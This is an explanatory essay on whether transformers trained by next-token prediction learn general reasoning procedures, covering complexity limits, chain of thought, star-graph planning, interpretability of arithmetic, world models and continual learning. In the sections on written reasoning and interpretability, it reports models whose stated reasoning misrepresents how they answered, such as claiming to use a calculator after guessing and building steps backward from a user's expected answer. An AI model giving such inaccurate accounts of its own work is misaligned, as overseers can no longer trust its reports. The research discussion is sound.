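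Swapping objects is a standard example. Five objects, A, B, C, D and E, start in places 1 to 5. Swapping places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4 changes the order from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, ECADB and finally ECDAB. Starting again from ABCDE and making the same swaps in reverse order gives DEBCA, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find the final order. With only two objects, counting would be enough, because their order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

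A network that has to give the final order at once doesn't need a layer for every swap. Any series of swaps has the same effect as one of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The network could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. It could then combine these results in pairs, and repeat. Ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

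Computer scientists doubt that any method can track the objects in a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are, but nobody has proved it impossible. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using many parallel gates, including gates that take a majority vote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹ (*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, 2025). If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most experts expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in one forward pass.

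The limit applies to much more than swaps. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other state-tracking problem in the same family can be converted into tracking five objects. The family includes tracking any machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a model cannot solve in one pass if similar conjectures hold, such as deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

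These theorems concern inputs of every length, so they don't identify the length at which a particular model fails. A network with enough layers for ten rounds of pairing could handle a thousand swaps, more than most people could manage in their heads. But the theorems do show that making a network larger doesn't guarantee it can do in a single pass everything a person can do with time and paper.

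### What written steps add

The network can instead write the order after every swap, as the models in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) do in one version of the task. To write the line after BCADE, it needs only that line and the next swap, of places 1 and 5. The first letter of the new line is the last letter of the old one, the next three letters stay the same, and the last is the old first letter. The four-thousandth swap is as easy as the fourth. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a transformer with only one or two layers can do each step.

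The written lines split a calculation that is too deep for one pass into many shallow ones, but n swaps then require about 5n letters.

Merrill and Sabharwal work out what a model gains from writing more text, based on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length, n. If that number grows only like the logarithm of n (about ten tokens for an input of a thousand), the model gains little and still can't solve the one-way street problem, assuming the usual conjectures. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can follow any machine with a fixed set of states, so it can track the swaps. If it grows like n², the model can also solve the one-way street problem.

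Transformers that can write a number of tokens that grows like any fixed power of the input's length, n, can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows like a fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Their proof assumes a small change to the usual design of the layers and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions. They note that running a large model for so many passes is probably impractical.

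The effect also appears in real networks. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) compares small transformers with and without written steps on four problems. Addition with a fixed modulus, as on a clock face, doesn't need a long series of steps. The other three problems, including the rearrangement of five objects, probably do need one. Written steps always helped on these three, and the improvement was very large for networks with few layers.

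So the third step of the argument, that the network can carry out the abilities, is much easier to defend if the model is allowed to write intermediate steps before it answers. But the training text must show it what to write. In the experiments with five objects, the researchers designed the written steps by hand, but a printed proof or a list of square roots often gives only the result.

### Being able to do it and being able to learn it

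The theorems about written steps show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) is mainly about this difference. It examines how many steps of planning a model can learn to do inside one forward pass when training shows it only the final answers.

The task uses a star-shaped network of numbered points, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. Suppose the centre is 7 and the branches are 7–12–3–45 and 7–30–8–21. The model is given the connections in random order, such as "3 45, 7 30, 12 3", along with the target, 45. It has to name the first point on the way from 7 to 45, which is 12. It can't tell which point is right by looking only at those next to the centre, so it has to trace the connections back from 45 to 3 and from 3 to 12. Xu and colleagues define depth as the number of points on a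 branch after the centre, which is three here. With two branches, a random guess is right half the time.

A separate copy of each model trained on each depth, so no copy could learn on short branches and then extend the method to longer ones. A small transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples, learned to plan three steps ahead but failed completely at four. Giving it 16 or 32 layers did not help. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B, which was already pretrained, also stopped at three. The larger Qwen 3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached five.

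Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they put three solved examples in the prompt and switched off its written reasoning. The model managed seven steps but failed at eight. Without the examples, it managed five steps.

Several results suggest that the networks could have computed more steps than they learned to. Models trained only on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long paths planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass. When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write out the path from the target back to the centre, all of them learned to solve twenty-step problems within about twenty weight updates.

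The team also taught the small transformer to write the path, then removed the written points one at a time during training. The transformer then solved problems with two branches of six points in a single pass, twice the depth it had learned without this training. The network could express the procedure all along, but training on answers alone had not found it.

The likely reason is that a partly correct procedure doesn't lower the loss on this task. A network that traces a five-step path back by three steps still has to guess, so training doesn't push it any further. Training on short paths first gives it a procedure it can extend to longer ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* had reported complete failure on graphs of this kind, and Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference between that result and theirs to the shorter paths they included.

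The limit for ordinary pretraining is hard to estimate. Textbooks and web pages contain easy and hard versions of the same problem, and many show some working, so they resemble the mixture of short and long paths more than the fixed-depth training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks may offer partial clues that star graphs lack. They also trained GPT-4o on just 100 examples and can't exclude that more data would raise its limit. Still, the results count against the assumption that a model will learn to do in its layers whatever reasoning a text skips. If a question is more than a few steps from its printed answer, and nothing in the training text helps the model learn those steps, it may memorise the answer instead, as the small transformer did with its training graphs at the depths where it failed.

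### Written steps as memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the steps a model writes in English can be necessary for its answer without describing how it reached that answer, even though they look like a record of its thinking. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. To solve anything difficult, they would have to write intermediate results on the board. But they might do several calculations in their head before writing one word, and they might use abbreviations that only they understand. A visitor who read the board could easily misunderstand how the person had worked on the problem.

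Similarly, the only new information a language model can carry from one forward pass to the next is the token it has written. (Programs that run the model store some internal results to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.) The tokens therefore work like a computer's memory, and the model needs to be able to use them in the next pass.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A formula gives each number from all the earlier ones, so a program that computes 42 by writing the sequence one number at a time needs every number it has written. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the program got 42, because it doesn't contain the formula. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second. A third could add 10 to every number, write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and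 subtract the 10 whenever it reads the list. All three get the right answer, but a reader would misunderstand the third list.

Likewise, the swap lines BACDE and BCADE show the order of the objects, but not how the network found the letter for each place.

Levy and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' written reasoning omitted something that had influenced their answers, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered correctly. These experiments show that written reasoning can mislead, but not how often it does in normal use. Levy and colleagues also consider why we might expect written reasoning to be somewhat honest. Because models learn from enormous amounts of human text, using "therefore" or "14" with its usual meaning may be easier for them than inventing a code.

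Whether the steps explain how the model reached its answer matters a great deal for the likeness claim, but not for the capability claim, as long as the steps lead to correct answers. A chain of thought that reads like a student's working is weak evidence that the model reasons like a student, because training rewards that resemblance, just as it rewards making the same errors as people.

### Errors in a long answer

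Long written reasoning also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks in 2023 that this is a fatal weakness of systems that write one token after another. Suppose every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, with no way back. Then an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end with probability

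(1 − e)ⁿ

If the model gets 99.9% of tokens right, the error rate per token, e, is 0.001. At 1,000 tokens, 37% of answers are free of errors, and at 5,000 tokens only 0.7% are. Raising the accuracy to 99.99% only postpones the decline, and the share falls to 0.7% at 50,000 tokens.

The argument describes some tasks well. A model might track five objects through 1,000 swaps by writing their order after each swap. If each new line has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 63% of runs will contain at least one mistake. A wrong line nearly always makes the final order wrong too, because each line depends on the one before.

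One reply is that errors are not independent. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token answers and misunderstands one problem in ten. It makes ten mistakes in each answer to a problem it misunderstands and none in the others. Its average accuracy is still 99.9% per token, yet 90% of its answers are free of errors. The share of long answers without errors depends on whether the errors are spread out or clustered, as well as on the average error rate.

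The other reply is that a model can correct itself. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it has a probability of 0.01 at each token of noticing and getting back on track. In the long run, the share of the time it spends on track is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The model has about a 91% chance of being on track at the end, whether it writes 1,000 tokens or 5,000. LeCun's formula is still arithmetically correct, but a wrong intermediate step no longer counts as leaving the set of correct answers, because the model can write that the step was wrong and try again before it gives its answer.

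The strength of the second reply depends on how well the model has learned to correct itself, and pretraining is not ideal for teaching that. Published text seldom includes the mistakes its writers found and fixed. Pretraining also never makes the network continue from its own mistakes, so it gets no practice correcting them. When a text already contains a mistake, as careless homework does, the most likely continuation may be another mistake. The error rate could therefore rise after the first one, and the chance of a correct answer would then fall even faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

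Levy and colleagues note that models do better on complex tasks when they write out their reasoning before answering. If every extra token carried a fixed and irreversible risk of error, longer reasoning would be more likely to hurt, so this result counts against the claim that writing token by token must fail. But many of the models that write at length have had extra training to do so, which makes their success weaker evidence of what training on prediction alone provides.

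*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a step that makes a model more certain of its answer from one that makes the right answer more probable. A step can do the first without the second. For example, the last-digit trick for square roots can make a model certain of a wrong answer.

They prove that if the steps in the training text carry information about the answers that follow, a model that matches the text closely enough will also write steps that carry information about its answers. But the training objective doesn't require those answers to be correct. In tests of sixteen open models on four sets of reasoning problems, when base models were more certain, they did not reliably give the right answer a higher probability. The connection was generally stronger after post-training, and training a model on worked solutions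 with correct answers also produced it. That training is also next-token prediction, so the base models' weakness came at least partly from a lack of suitable text. Even after post-training, the connection could weaken on problems that were too hard for the model.

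## Which procedure training finds

A system can predict a process well without resembling it, as with the programmer who runs a Python program in her head. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* makes the same point about text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model released several years ago. The model had to continue the transcript of a Python session in which a user sets *a* to 3 and *b* to 5, swaps them and asks for *a* / *b*. Its probabilities might match a person's, but according to the essay, the two probably come from very different mechanisms.

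A commenter objected that the essay compares the model with a person doing a different job, because anyone who has to write down probabilities stops and builds an explicit model of the program. The commenter suggested a fairer comparison with many experienced Python programmers who each make a snap judgement about the next token. The commenter thinks networks work much as people do when they judge by intuition, and likens GPT-4's chess to that of a slightly drunk grandmaster playing fast and blindfolded. One could test this by training a person and a transformer on the same unfamiliar sequence and checking whether they make the same errors. The essayist answered that comparing errors would not be convincing without evidence about the mechanisms behind them.

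Some researchers have since designed tasks on which a shortcut and a general procedure give different answers. Others have examined the calculations inside trained networks.

### A shortcut that fits almost every token

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan use the star-shaped graphs that later work used to measure planning depth. Here the model has to write the whole path, not only the first node (point) after the centre. In the earlier example, where the arms are 7–12–3–45 and 7–30–8–21 and the target is 45, the correct continuation is "7 12 3 45".

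Every example uses new numbers, so the network can't memorise a map. It can solve every example by tracing the arm back from the target, then writing it out forwards.

But when the network has to predict 3 during training, the text already contains the correct 12, so the network only needs to find the connection that starts with 12 and copy the other number. It can get 45 from 3 the same way, without ever using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's unintentional cues.

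The lookup fails only at the first node after the centre, because two connections start with 7. A network that guesses there has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on that token and almost none on the others. To do better, it must learn the entire backward trace from the loss on that one token. The later nodes could have helped, since finding that 3 comes just before 45 is one step of the trace, but once the lookup predicts them, their loss is too small to change the weights much.

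As in the experiments on planning depth, a partly correct trace doesn't lower the loss. Suppose each step back could be any of ten simple operations, such as "find this number in the list and copy the one before it". A trace of four steps then has 10⁴ = 10,000 possible versions, and only one beats guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the arm. They also name exceptions, such as a network that happens to repeat the same operation at every step and so has only ten versions to try.

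They trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 examples each. They then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of paths that GPT-2 large got completely right. The node counts include the centre.

| Graph | Ordinary training | True path hidden during training | Path written backwards |
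|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the accuracy is close to one divided by the number of arms, which is what a network would get by picking an arm at random and following it. To confirm that the networks were doing this, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen first node after the centre. On all but the largest graphs, the networks nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

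Two changes to training fixed the failure. The first replaced the true nodes before each prediction with a meaningless placeholder, so the lookup had no node to use. GPT-2 large then learned several of the graphs almost perfectly, and it learned the later nodes first, as a network would if it worked back from the target. The small networks mostly failed to learn this way. The second change was to train on the path in reverse, "45 3 12 7", where each node can be found with a single lookup. So GPT-2 large could carry out the backward steps, but ordinary training on forward paths did not lead it to combine them.

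Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in stories. A novelist may plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but a model can learn to predict the resolution from the pages before it without learning that the novelist planned it first. They didn't test this on stories, and they acknowledge that they didn't test very large models and that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

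### How far the failure extends

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with two million examples. The network also failed when it had to predict only the first node, which left no later nodes to predict by lookup. The lookup therefore hinders learning indirectly, by using up the tokens that could have taught the network the task in smaller pieces.

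A second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), restored the smaller pieces. Small transformers learned the task by next-token prediction when the training hid some of the earlier nodes, mixed graphs of different sizes, or sometimes named a node in the middle of the arm as the target. Training on branching trees also prepared a network for star graphs, although training on star graphs themselves did not. Several of these changes left the lookup available, but they all trained the network on short versions of the problem alongside long ones. Each change worked on small graphs and stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous.

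Frydenlund concludes that the original task is fragile and that the problem should be weaker in complex tasks. The first conclusion has good support. The second is a reasonable guess, but all the experiments used tiny networks and artificial graphs.

The original experiments counted the loss only on the path, whereas pretraining counts it on every token of a text. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) counted the loss on the list of connections as well. Their 12-layer transformer then got over 95% of paths right in most settings. It saw up to 50 million different examples, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used. Training with the same number of examples but a loss on the path alone did not succeed. Trainin and colleagues can't yet explain why predicting a shuffled list helps so much. The number of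 examples the transformer needed rose steeply with the size of the graph.

In other recent experiments, the results depended heavily on whether a shortcut was available. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy even with more data or more weights. When the network also had to predict the token after next, it reached 100% with half a million examples, though it still wrote its answers one token at a time. The paper then tested trees in which the correct path forks at every node, so copying the next number from the list is never enough. On these trees, next-token prediction improved with more data and larger networks, though predicting several tokens usually worked better.

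The difference can also be large outside graphs. In one type of logic puzzle, the network had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a set of conditions. A network trained to predict only the next token solved 10.4% of the puzzles, and one trained to predict seven tokens ahead solved 87.5%. On an arithmetic game, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Huang and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024, predicted several tokens during training, so results about pure next-token prediction don't apply exactly to every modern system.

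*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) takes another approach, training networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports close to 100% on star graphs. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism of next-token training to small open-ended tasks, such as inventing a new puzzle. There, too, next-token training led to more memorisation and less varied answers than training to predict several tokens at once.

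The data and training objective together may not determine which procedure a network learns. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) trained diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order, on graphs with five arms. Some runs learned to work back from the target and solved the task. Others guessed forwards from the centre, much as next-token models do. The paper attributes the difference to the random starting weights and chance during training.

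GPT-5.4 could plan several steps ahead on such graphs, so this doesn't mean that current language models choose arms at random. The task is more useful for showing that a network can fit nearly every token of a text and still not learn the general procedure, even when it has the capacity for it.

### How models add

In the path-finding task, researchers can tell the procedures apart by their answers. But many procedures for ordinary arithmetic give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the network to see which one it uses.

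In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. Its parts, called features, each respond to something people can often describe, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features were active and how strongly each contributed to other features and to the answer.

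For 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One used the rough size of the numbers to estimate a sum of about 92. The other used only the last digits. It contained a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. Together, the routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the 1. The graph contained no such procedure. One would expect this explanation from a model trained on human text, which contains many like it. For this model and this sum, the graph is evidence against Scott Alexander's suggestion that people and models both do ordinary sums by steps like carrying the one.

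The method is still more than a memorised answer, because the same two routes can handle thousands of sums, including ones that never appeared in the training text. If the last digit is certain, possible answers are ten apart, so the method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. When the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. For longer numbers, the estimate would have to be just as close, or the network would need similar tables for the other digits.

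In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several open models, including Llama 3 8B, do short sums by combining simple rules. A small set of neurons accounted for most of the models' performance on these sums, and each neuron followed its own rule. One might respond when the result lies within a certain range, and another when one of the numbers has a certain remainder after division. Each active neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer usually gets the largest total increase. When the team switched off the neurons for a particular rule, accuracy fell most on the sums to which that rule applied.

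Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". It generalises to sums the model hasn't seen, as long as enough rules cover them. It is therefore better than a list of memorised sums but worse than the school method, which works for numbers of any length. A procedure like this doesn't fit the usual contrast between understanding and memorising.

### How Claude keeps track of line length

Training produced a more orderly procedure for a less obvious task, predicting line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were and whether the next word would fit. The model receives tokens of different lengths without their letters, and the text doesn't include character counts, so the model has to learn to count from the positions of the breaks alone.

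Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a space with a few dimensions. Nearby counts, such as 41 and 42, lie close together. Another curve represents the line width. Some attention heads in effect rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the line is nearly full. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

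The procedure isn't tied to one line width or to particular words. It also differs from that of a typist, who sees the margin approaching. The paper compares it to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a certain location, but doesn't claim that people count characters with such cells. Inserting the characters "@@", which often occur in listings of changes to computer code, drew the attention of the counting heads away from the last line break and made the prediction worse. A procedure can evidently work across ordinary text and still fail on an unusual string of characters.

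### What the tools can miss

An attribution graph describes the readable network that researchers built, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that this network only approximates the original model. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they describe are among these successes, and the calculations the method failed to explain may well be messier.

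Researchers can check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one test, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and the model had to suggest what else to ask her. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and these contributed to the model's question about other signs of the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion changed to a question about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* takes this as evidence that the network had connected symptoms with competing diagnoses, and had not just matched a phrase in the prompt. The test supports the main connections in the graph, but many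 smaller contributions remain unchecked.

Using the model's own account in place of these tools is also risky. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a problem on which Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, while the graph indicated that it had guessed. In a related case, a user supplied an expected answer, and the network started from that number and produced steps that would lead to it, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

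All the Claude results come from a model that had already been through post-training, which may partly explain some of the procedures. The study of heuristics is better evidence about pretraining because it included base models.

### Boards, streets and orbits

Researchers can test whether a network has learned the system that produced its training text, rather than explain single answers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs and turn over the opponent's discs that they enclose. The team trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the board or the rules.

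After training, only about 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves. Memorization can't explain this, because there are far more possible games than training examples. The team also removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move, about a quarter of all possible games. When they tested the network on those games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

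The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when it read from an untrained transformer. A successful probe doesn't prove that the transformer uses the information, so they also altered the activity to represent a different board. The predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including newer ones such as Qwen 2.5, and again found information about the board.

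The network may have a general representation of the board but update it with a bag of heuristics. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that many neurons update the board by narrow rules, each of which covers a particular pattern of moves and discs.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a patchwork with more obvious faults. The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given two street corners, the models wrote a legal route almost every time. The researchers then tested whether the models had a consistent map. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same next turns, but the models often treated such routes differently. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the models' directions, it included nonexistent streets that would have to pass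 over other streets.

These errors affected the directions once a journey became unusual. When the researchers replaced the model's preferred turn with another legal one at only 1% of turns, the share of successful journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds for a model trained on shortest routes. A person with an accurate map could find a new route from the next corner.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a second team led by Vafa (2025) trained a transformer to predict the orbits of simulated planets, which it did very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions looked nothing like this, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.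 The team also gave leading language models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, examples of the true forces in the prompt, but the models' predictions did not follow Newton's law either.

Predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a network that learned something like Kepler's rules would have done what the training required. The result is therefore weak evidence that the transformer had no general procedure for orbits. It is better evidence against the idea that a network learns the causes of what it predicts accurately, as Ilya Sutskever suggested about text.

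### Learning from methods and reciting answers

Othello and taxi routes are much narrower than human writing. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the sources of reasoning in ordinary pretraining text. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each of 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, they estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced the model's answer. They couldn't retrain the models without each document, so they approximated mathematically what would change.

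For factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, the most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to demonstrate the method, for example with a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas factual questions rarely shared influential documents.

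This counts against the view that the models only retrieve answers. The team examined only a small part of the training data, so the answers may have appeared in documents outside the sample. But the answers to the factual questions did turn up, though that sample was also small. The questions were also easy, and a network may learn from many worked examples without learning the exact method they demonstrate. The bag of heuristics for addition would also fit this result.

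In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested how far such learning carries over by changing a rule in each of eleven familiar tasks. One was addition in base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base nine, 36 + 47 is 84 instead of the base-ten answer, 83, because 6 + 7 makes one nine with 4 left over. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

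GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much less accurate in base nine. Across the tasks, models usually did better than chance under the altered rules but clearly worse than under the familiar ones. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the altered rules, so misreading the prompt doesn't explain most of the difference.

People would also make more mistakes in base nine, especially in a hurry, so a decline alone doesn't show that a model lacks a general procedure for addition. But a person who understands carrying can adapt it with time and paper, and GPT-4 still fell short when it wrote out its steps. These figures describe models from 2023 and are out of date. The design is still useful because it separates skill at a familiar version of a task from skill at the task in general, which a single score on the familiar version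 can't do.

### What favours a general procedure

More varied data makes shortcuts fail more often. For example, every square root that isn't a whole number adds to the loss of a network that uses the last-digit trick. In the taxi experiment, models trained on random journeys had more accurate maps and coped better with detours than those trained on the shortest routes, even though real drivers prefer short routes. In the same study, an Othello model trained on random games tracked the board more consistently than one trained on championship games, where good players avoid most legal moves. In both cases, the models learned less about the underlying system from skilled human behaviour than from random behaviour. The Othello models were also trained on different amounts of data, so variety may not fully explain that result.

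Variety in difficulty also helps, as Frydenlund found with graphs of different sizes. Ordinary text usually has this variety, but it has less where people nearly always write about the same few cases.

A larger network can represent more complicated procedures, but it can also store more special cases. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, size made no difference on the star graphs, where a lookup could predict nearly every token. It helped on the trees, where a lookup could predict fewer of them. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the larger model relied less on documents that contained the answers. Scale seems to help most when the general procedure already improves predictions for many tokens in the training data.

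Another influence is pressure to compress, meaning anything in training that favours a compact solution over a long list of cases. For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 positions, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these roughly 3,800 sums, but it began to get the rest right only after much more training. By then, it was representing numbers as angles and adding them as rotations, a compact method that works for every pair. The switch to this method depended on weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the weights and so makes a large memorised table hard to maintain.

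But compression can't be the full explanation. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had transformers memorise the connections of a huge star graph, so the prompt didn't need to list them. They then trained the transformers on three quarters of the graph's arms to name the first node on the way to a given end point. On the remaining arms, the transformers were right up to 100% of the time, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. Next-token training had failed on tiny graphs when the connections were in the prompt.

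The networks had placed the nodes of each arm close together in their internal space, rather than storing the connections as a simple table. To find the right first node, they only had to pick the one nearest to the end point. This arrangement appeared even when a network was trained only on single connections, never on a path. In small test cases, it was no more compact than a table and took about a hundred training steps to form, compared with two for a table. It also appeared without weight decay. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can partly explain the arrangement in a much simpler two-layer network, but not yet in transformers.

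## Whether imitation can copy the ability to keep learning

In the star-graph experiments, transformers learned to use a graph far better when training had stored it in their weights than when it was only in the prompt. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the much broader argument that a language model with fixed weights can use the concepts it learned in training, but can't keep building new ones on top of them as people do over years of study.

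If Byrnes is right, the capability claim fails for an important part of human reasoning, even if models match experts at their daily work. A fifteen-year-old can become a leading specialist by thirty-five, and he thinks no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning in between. He calls such learning "real" continual learning, as opposed to keeping track of information such as a user's preferences.

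### Copying a learner

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns the video game Breakout by playing it. It starts with random weights and estimates how many points each move will lead to. As it plays, an update rule adjusts the weights to make the estimates more accurate. Over a million rounds, it goes from random moves to skilled play.

Suppose a transformer learns from a record of all this to predict the program's next move, and developers then freeze its weights and let it play. It may play as well as the program did at the end of the record. The program itself could go on improving over the next ten million moves and find strategies it had never used before, but Byrnes predicts that the transformer would not.

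The program improves by changing its weights, and each change depends on the ones before. The copy's weights no longer change, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of updates in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading the prompt. Byrnes accepts that transformers can imitate a few updates this way, but one forward pass allows too few successive steps to imitate millions. He concludes that the only practical way to learn what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer just imitating.

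Byrnes objects to imitation by the networks we have, but grants that an ideal predictor such as Solomonoff induction could copy the learner. This theoretical method considers every possible computer program, favours the shorter ones, and predicts with those that fit the data so far. One of these programs is the deep Q network with its update rule, so with enough data the method would in effect run the learner and improve along with it. No real computer could do this. Training a transformer searches only the functions that a transformer can compute, and at best finds the one closest to the learner.

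Byrnes also thinks that letting the model write intermediate steps makes no difference. In theory it does, since a transformer that writes enough steps can imitate an ordinary computer. But suppose the game-playing program has a million weights and makes a million updates. Writing out every weight after every update would take at least 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹² tokens, or more than 300 years at 100 tokens per second. This rules out only the most literal method. A model might find an approximation that takes much less computation, and Byrnes has no proof that it can't.

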